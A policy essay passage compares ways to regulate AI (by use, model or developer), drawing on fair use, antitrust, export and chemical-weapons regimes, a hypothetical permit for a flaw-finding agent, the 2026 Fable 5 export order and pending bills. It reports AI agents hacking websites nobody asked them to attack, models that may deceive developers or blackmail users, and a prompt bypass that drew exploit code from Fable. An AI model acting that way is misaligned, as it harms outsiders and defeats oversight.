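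Several scholars have sorted fair use decisions into clusters, such as parody, news reporting and copying by search engines, and found that the outcome is usually predictable within a cluster. In *The Sub Rosa Rules of Copyright Fair Use*, Hughes builds on that work and argues that courts use the four-factor standard to create specific exceptions that work like rules. One of his examples, which Travis quotes, protects searchable databases that do not replace the works they copy. Google's book search fits this exception, while ROSS's search engine falls outside it because it competed with Westlaw.

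All these studies cover only disputes that led to a written opinion. Clear cases often settle or never reach a court, so doubtful ones are probably over-represented. But a defendant already in court can add a weak fair use argument at little cost. The 40 percent figure is therefore not the chance that an ordinary act of copying is fair.

Older results may also be a poor guide to new cases. A developer with a novel use has no cluster of similar cases to rely on yet. Even for established uses, the law can shift, and Travis argues that fair use has declined in recent years. One of his examples is a dispute over a clip in Netflix's documentary series *Tiger King*. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the use was not fair. It later withdrew that ruling, and in 2026 it decided for Netflix. AI training is newer still, and the two California judges who ruled on it within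 two days of each other in June 2025 disagreed about market dilution.

American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, so the theoretical maximum for the roughly 500,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would have been $75 billion. Even a developer with good arguments might prefer to settle rather than accept a small chance of losing that much.

One proposed remedy is to let people ask in advance whether a use is lawful. Travis describes Michael Carroll's 2007 proposal for a Fair Use Board, an agency to which people could choose to apply for advisory rulings and letters protecting those who relied on them. A similar option could suit low-risk AI uses, since a hospital could apply for a ruling if it wanted certainty, or go ahead without one and accept the legal risk.

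### Antitrust's rule of reason

American antitrust law uses both methods. Judges treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the firms' reasons. They judge most other business restraints under the rule of reason, a standard despite its name, which compares the harm a practice does to competition with its benefits. Only benefits to competition count. *Rule or Reason?* (Carrier and Lemley, 2025) explains that courts regularly reject the argument that competition is bad for a particular industry.

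Under the test, the plaintiff first has to show a significant harm to competition, such as higher prices, or that the defendant has enough market power to cause one. The defendant then has to offer a legitimate justification. If it does, the plaintiff can reply that the restraint is unnecessary or that the defendant could achieve the same goal in a less restrictive way. Courts then weigh harms against benefits, though some appeals courts omit this last step.

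Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, reviewed 738 federal decisions from between February 1999 and May 2009 that mentioned the rule of reason, and kept the 222 in which a court had reached a final judgment. Of these, 215 ended at the first step because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition. Courts weighed harms against benefits in only five, and defendants won 221 of the 222.

Carrier's earlier study, of 495 cases from 1977 to 1999, found that 84 percent ended at the first step. Carrier and Lemley report that courts balanced in only one of a further 180 cases up to February 2021. Over the whole period, courts balanced in 26 of 897 cases, or about 3 percent.

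One of the rare cases concerned a hospital that required minimum training for doctors performing caesarean sections. The requirement shut out family doctors, and the hospital had the entire local market. The court accepted that this harmed competition but decided that the benefit to quality of care offset the harm. An AI authority would often face a similar question, because a safety requirement can both protect the public and keep smaller companies out.

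Carrier's figures probably understate plaintiffs' success. He excluded decisions that refused to end a case early, so he did not count plaintiffs who survived that stage and then settled on good terms. He also could not count the balancing that juries do.

The rule of reason is fairly predictable in practice because the plaintiff has to prove a difficult point first, but predictable decisions can still be wrong. Carrier and Lemley argue that courts' shortcuts depend on economic judgments that are "frequently wrong, or at least contestable", and that judges should do more balancing. In the formula, the shortcuts reduce c but may increase e.

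A permit authority would face the same choice about who bears the burden of proof, and that choice could matter more than the wording of the test. There is little evidence about a new AI use when someone first proposes it, so if applicants have to prove that a use is safe, many harmless uses will never start. If the authority has to prove that a use is dangerous, many dangerous uses will go ahead.

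Antitrust courts have also changed how they judge some practices as they gained experience. They created per se rules after seeing many similar cases and concluding that a practice almost never helped competition. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved several practices back to the rule of reason, including minimum resale prices in 2007. An authority that writes rules for AI from its early decisions should expect to reverse some of those rules.

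### Time, cost and volume

Courts issue few decisions under even the most frequently applied of these standards. Lerner, Hartman and Wilcher, of a law clinic at the University of California, Irvine, found 72 federal fair use opinions between January 2019 and late February 2021, or about 33 a year. Licensing offices handle far more cases. Different parties bear the costs in each system, so the table describes who pays instead of giving amounts.

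| System | Time | Who bears the main costs | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use | Ten years from lawsuit to appeal ruling for Google, six for ROSS | Both sides in the lawsuit | 72 opinions in 26 months |
| Rule of reason | Varies, but nearly all the cases in Carrier's 2009 study ended without a trial | Both sides, including for economic evidence | 897 final decisions, 1977–2021 |
| Section 1201 exemptions | Nearly 17 months in the 2024 round | Petitioners, on behalf of everyone the exemption covers | 25 new or expanded requests and 43 renewal petitions in the current round |
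| FDA and intended use | 11 months from warning to closure for WHOOP | Sellers who seek clearance, and the FDA when it enforces | 14 retatrutide sellers warned from December 2024 to May 2026 |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Yearly declarations | Companies, governments and the OPCW | 200 industry inspections in 2025 |
| US export licences | 38 days on average | Exporters and government reviewers | 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023 |
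| EU high-risk AI | Usually no wait for official approval | Providers, who mostly assess themselves | No enforcement record yet |
| AI companies' vetted cyber access | Anthropic's targets are two days or two weeks, depending on the tier | Applicants and the AI company | Not published |

The volumes are hard to compare because some decisions affect far more people than others. An export licence covers a particular exporter's sales, while a section 1201 exemption can cover every university in the country. A fair use ruling decides one dispute but may guide thousands of people who never go to court. An expensive decision can therefore be good value if enough people can rely on it.

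Export licensing is the closest comparison to a large permit scheme for AI. The office handled about 150 applications per working day and approved the great majority, so its reviewers spent much of their time on sales it was going to allow. If an AI authority received as many applications, it would want a way to identify the easy ones before a specialist read them.

### A permit for an agent that finds security flaws

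Suppose a small security company wants to use an AI agent to search its clients' software for flaws. (The company, the authority and all the figures are invented.) The agent runs on a hosted model. It reads code, attacks a copy of the software to confirm each suspected flaw and drafts a repair. Some clients also want the agent to test systems in daily use.

These activities carry different risks, so the authority would do better to split the application than to give one answer for the whole agent.

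| Activity | Route | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and reporting suspected flaws | Class permit | The code is public or its owner agrees |
| Attacking an isolated copy | Presumed approval after 15 working days | The agent cannot reach other systems |
| Attacking a system in daily use | Individual review | The system's owner authorises each test |

To have an agent read code, the company would register under a class permit and could start at once. It would name the agent and the model's supplier, and agree to report flaws privately to whoever maintains the software. Some criminals might also register to use an agent this way, but reviewing each application would seldom expose them, because their paperwork could look the same as an honest company's.

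For attacks on an isolated copy, the authority could presume that the use is acceptable if the company submits specified evidence, including a description of how the test environment is cut off from the internet and the results of a trial with forbidden targets placed within the agent's reach, recording whether the agent attacks them. The model's supplier could file its safety test results once, and later applicants could refer to them. The permit would take effect if the authority did not object within 15 working days.

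An official would still check briefly for warning signs, such as a client that does not appear to own the software. A warning sign would move the application to individual review, and the company would lose the benefit of the presumption. Antitrust courts sometimes take a similar "quick look", in which judges check whether a restraint has any plausible benefit to competition and, if it does, give it the full analysis.

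Tests on live systems would always need individual review. If the client is a hospital, an attack that exposes a flaw could also shut down a system the staff need. The reviewer would ask when the tests will run, who can stop the agent, and who owns each system, since the hospital may rent its patient records software from another company that must also consent. The authority might allow tests on the appointment system, with a person approving each attack, and refuse them on machines connected to patients.

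The permit for live testing could expire after a year, with renewal depending on the company's record of incidents. If the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one during that year, the company should repeat its trial before switching, because the earlier trial no longer shows how the agent behaves. The authority could let code reading continue in the meantime but pause live tests until it has seen the new results.

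Audits would replace some of the checking that the authority gave up at the start. An inspector could choose a random sample of the agent's logs and compare every target with the owner's written consent. The supplier's records would help show whether the company had deleted any logs. This would catch a company that had registered only to read code but was attacking live systems, which the authority could not tell from the registration form.

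The savings could be large. Suppose the authority receives 1,000 requests a year to use such agents. Reviewing each one individually at $50,000 would cost $50 million. If 800 qualified for the class permit at $500 each, 150 for presumed approval at $10,000, and 50 for individual review at $50,000, the decisions would cost $4.4 million. Auditing a tenth of the 950 simpler cases at $20,000 each would add $1.9 million.

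That saves $43.7 million a year, or $46,000 for each request that avoids individual review, not counting the cost of writing the conditions. The simpler routes are worthwhile unless they cause more than $46,000 in extra harm per request on average. If they added ten percentage points to the error rate, as the rule did in the earlier example, they would no longer be worthwhile once the average mistake did more than $460,000 in harm. A mistake in reading code would usually do much less harm than that, but an attack that disabled a hospital's equipment could do far more.

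## Risks that do not depend on a declared use, and the case for regulating models or developers

A permit for the security company's agent could limit which systems it attacks, but that limit doesn't help if an agent attacks systems nobody told it to attack. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI models hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI agents also hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Neither attack arose from a customer's declared use, so a permit authority would have had no application to refuse.

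The argument over whether to regulate uses, models or developers is largely about how much of AI's danger is like this.

### The case for regulating uses

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have usually regulated what people do with a technology, not how engineers build it. If someone injures another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the manufacturer. American lawmakers likewise held websites and users responsible for breaking the law but put no duties on the internet's basic protocols.

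Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm with holdings in AI companies, some of which would benefit from avoiding rules on building models. One of his main arguments is that start-ups like these cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated rule, as a large developer can. The argument holds for rules that apply to every company, but lawmakers can exempt small ones, as California did from its heavier duties.

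The hammer comparison works for tools that do little without a user and can injure only a few people at a time. The law does control the manufacture of more dangerous products. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making a nerve agent for use as a weapon, even if someone else would carry out the attack. Perault says new laws should address risks for which there is evidence, and there is more evidence about AI agents now than when he wrote in January 2025.

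His argument also supports permits for AI uses less than his title suggests. He wants prosecutors to have the training and money to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade, which govern conduct without requiring a permit in advance.

John deVadoss, writing in *IEEE Spectrum*, supports regulating uses partly because models are easy to copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, regulators cannot recall them, but they can still supervise a bank or hospital that uses the model. This is a good reason to have rules for banks and hospitals. But a criminal who downloads the weights will not apply for a permit to use them, which is a reason to examine a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

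### Free speech and published models

DeVadoss also argues that limits on publishing models may conflict with American free speech law. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel in California ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before anyone speaks). The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

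In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the ban in section 1201 addressed what the program did, not what it expressed. A law on model weights would probably face the same argument over whether it targets function or expression. People don't read weights for a message, but researchers publish them to share their work, and a model can produce essays as well as attacks on computer networks.

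Licensing uses of AI would still raise the constitutional problem of restricting speech. If the government required a permit to write political commentary with a chatbot, it would be licensing speech more directly than if it restricted the model's weights. A permit requirement for using AI to attack computer systems would be much safer legally. The free speech argument therefore depends more on which activities a rule restricts than on whether the rule applies to models or uses.

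### Risks that arise before or outside a customer's use

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules handle several of the most serious risks from advanced AI poorly. During training, before it has any customers, a model may learn to deceive people. Customers usually cannot detect this tendency and may be deceived themselves. A rule about a user's purpose also makes little sense if the model blackmails that user.

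Other risks come from how the developer runs its business. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. A developer might also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, without selling it.

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that a developer is a user too. A law could define training, testing and internal research as uses that require permits. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a use-based rule could address some of the risks in the trading example. But testing a model is a legitimate purpose, so asking about the purpose would not reveal much. The authority would need to ask how the developer confines the model, who can access its weights and what happens if it misbehaves. A permit made up of conditions on these matters would in practice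 regulate the developer.

The size of the deception risk is less certain. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged in 2025 that the evidence came from early experiments and that people disputed whether models would behave the same way elsewhere. The 2026 incidents show that models can harm outsiders without a customer's involvement, but not how often models deliberately deceive their developers. A law can still require developers to investigate that before anyone knows the answer.

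Ball and Ramakrishnan's second argument is that legislators cannot list the future uses of a general-purpose model, some of which may be entirely new kinds of scientific or commercial work. This is a strong objection to a fixed list, but a weaker one to a general test like that in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers chemicals nobody has invented yet. However, a general test makes it harder for people to tell in advance whether it covers them.

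Their third argument is that use-based rules burden more people. They estimated that only five to ten American firms were developing frontier AI, while Texas's HB 1709 would have imposed paperwork on companies throughout the economy. They also cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries benefit from a general-purpose technology mainly by using it widely. If every new use of AI needs an impact assessment, senior managers will probably be the ones to decide whether to use it, and employees will experiment less.

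This is a fair criticism of HB 1709, but a permit scheme for a few dangerous uses would affect far fewer people. Rules for developers cannot replace every rule for users, because a developer can test a model thoroughly and still not know that an employer will give it biased records and let it choose whom to fire. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to frontier risks and accept that some uses may need their own rules.

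### Why a good threshold for models is hard to find

Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise model-based rules, especially those based on training compute. In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It did better with more computing time per question, which a measure of training compute does not include. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

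Training compute is also hard to measure. Developers once used about 99 percent of it to teach a model to predict text. By 2025, industry observers thought that training after this stage accounted for 10 to 20 percent. A law has to specify whether to count failed training runs, the compute used to generate artificial training data, and any learning that continues after release. If states set different counting rules, a model may be covered in one state and exempt in another, and developers may adjust their training to stay just below the threshold.

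Still, a compute threshold can be useful as a first screen, because a developer can apply it before training starts. It becomes dangerous if regulators treat every model below it as safe.

A law could instead apply to models with a proven dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Their objection is reasonable if developers decide whether to test, but it matters much less if every large developer must let outsiders test its models, because developers could then no longer avoid the rule by not looking.

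Some people want an agency to approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell explain why the comparison fits poorly. The product is hard to define because companies keep modifying and combining models. Regulators are deeply uncertain about the possible harms, some of which may spread from one system to others. Many organisations also share the work of building and running a system.

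Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a drug manufacturer seldom does anything to make a drug riskier after it has left the factory. An AI developer, by contrast, can weaken a model's safeguards overnight. A single approval would therefore need to be followed by continuing supervision.

The FDA approves a drug only for stated uses, which people who propose an "FDA for AI" tend to overlook. An agency that approved a general-purpose model without specifying its uses would have a much harder job than the FDA.

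### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research, their suggested threshold, to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. One advantage of regulating the company is that the law would not have to define a "new" model. A covered company could report every few months on any dangerous abilities it had found, and again before any decision likely to substantially increase its systems' abilities or risks.

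A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and the split would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers is harder to answer. If a group spending a few million dollars can modify a published model to help make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold will not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good answer. They think such a world might require strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

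They also consider mixed triggers. A law could cover any developer that had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, and regulators would then supervise the whole company, including its staff vetting and its smaller models. This would keep the problems of counting compute, but a covered developer's risky small models would be supervised even if they were below the threshold.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

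On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

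The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

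Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order took away an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. But those tests covered only the outputs in Amazon's report, and the government may reasonably have worried about what else a bypass could allow.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that lets the department require a licence from a single company. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited an end-use control on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but it covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

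It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Giving a foreign employee the weights probably does, since the weights are the technology itself. But a customer only sends a prompt and receives an answer, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could argue that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat a technology as released merely because someone could extract it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

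The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company has promised the government earlier access to major new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

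The dispute was over one kind of task and ended with a filter for it, but in the meantime people who used Fable to write fiction or summarise contracts also lost access. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block the disputed requests by a deadline. The government replies that it had asked for a fix and Anthropic had refused.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the process to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters do not require review by other departments. The best argument for such a power is speed, since a serious flaw may need action before a public consultation could be held, but the need for speed does not justify withholding the government's reasons afterwards.

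Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval of AI but thinks the White House has created something worse, because a formal agency would at least have to publish standards, give reasons and allow appeals. The president's order of 2 June described government testing before release as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they decline it. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

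R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint, since the company could switch off both models worldwide within hours. The objection would be much stronger if Anthropic had published the models' weights.

### Proposals in Congress

Rozenshtein concluded that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress needs to set standards and a process. As of early December 2026, three bills would do this, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

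| Proposal | Who would test | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

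All three proposals focus on models and developers and give little weight to the customer's purpose. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. The SAFE AI Act would reach further inside companies, because it covers models that a developer uses but never sells. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so the owner of a website hacked by a model in this way could sue its developer.

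The original FRONTIER Act, from July, had three tiers of coverage that combined the 10^26 threshold with the developer's size, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill also addressed risks that rules about customers miss. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), its definition of a "critical safety incident" included loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

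The July bill's federal rules would also have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while states generally kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A state could then have run a permit scheme for AI uses. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum and added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself.

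A coalition of advocacy groups had asked for stronger measures in September. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies' voluntary disclosures reveal only what the companies choose to share. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could halt models without most of the standards meant to guide that decision.

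The bills' prospects are unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. But the new members take office in January, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" and leaves room for states to set their own safeguards.

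Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also asked for regulation. Days before the Fable order, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposes that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

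That waiting period is partly a use-based rule. The model's strength would trigger it, but it would restrict only AI research inside the company. Similarly, the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI development, and Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. Both proposals regulate one of the developer's own purposes, which ordinary customers would hardly notice.

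### Letting capability decide who needs a permit

A law could combine the approaches by requiring permits based on capability and granting them based on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar. Its schedules list the chemicals that need close monitoring, but whether holding them is lawful depends on the purpose.

For AI, the first step would be to test the models of every developer above a spending or compute threshold for a few dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks. The regulator would then compare the results with what people can already do using existing tools. If a model adds little, nobody would need a permit, and ordinary law would apply to its users. Anthropic proposes a similar comparison for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. It would also consider how many tasks the bypass unlocks, how easily someone could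 turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

If the model adds a lot, the developer could still offer the public a version with the dangerous abilities blocked. Only people who wanted those abilities would apply for a permit, and they would have to show a legitimate purpose, such as testing software with its owner's consent. Anthropic had arranged Fable and Mythos in much this way before the government stepped in. A hospital's security team would need a permit, but a problem with its access would not interrupt the work of a novelist, who would not need one.

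The developer would have duties that do not depend on any customer, such as protecting the weights, reporting incidents and controlling its own use of the model.

| Risk | Who can do most about it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or training methods | Developer | Security duties for large developers |
| Deception or loss of control | Developer | Testing and containment before any use, including internal use |
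| Expert help with cyberattacks | Developer and user | Blocked by default, with permits for legitimate work |
| Unfair hiring or lending | Organisation using the system | Rules for that use, whatever the model |

The public version is only as safe as its safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to bypasses. The response to a bypass should depend on how much it unlocks. If it exposes one minor ability, the developer could fix the flaw while the service continues. If it gives anyone access to a whole class of dangerous abilities, the unrestricted model is in effect available without a permit, and the regulator would have good reason to suspend the public version.

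The regulator would also need to stop requiring permits for abilities as they become widely available. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws as Fable in Amazon's report. Once anyone can get an ability from several sources, requiring a permit for it mostly inconveniences honest users, and the regulator should instead put its effort into helping people defend themselves.

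Permits sorted by purpose also assume that the model will do what the permit holder wants. A hospital may have a good reason to use an agent to attack its own network, but that reason does not prevent the agent from then attacking someone else's. The regulator would have to decide whether the developer can control the model before considering any applicant's purpose. If the developer cannot, the regulator should refuse everyone, including the developer's own researchers, except for tests in a closed environment.
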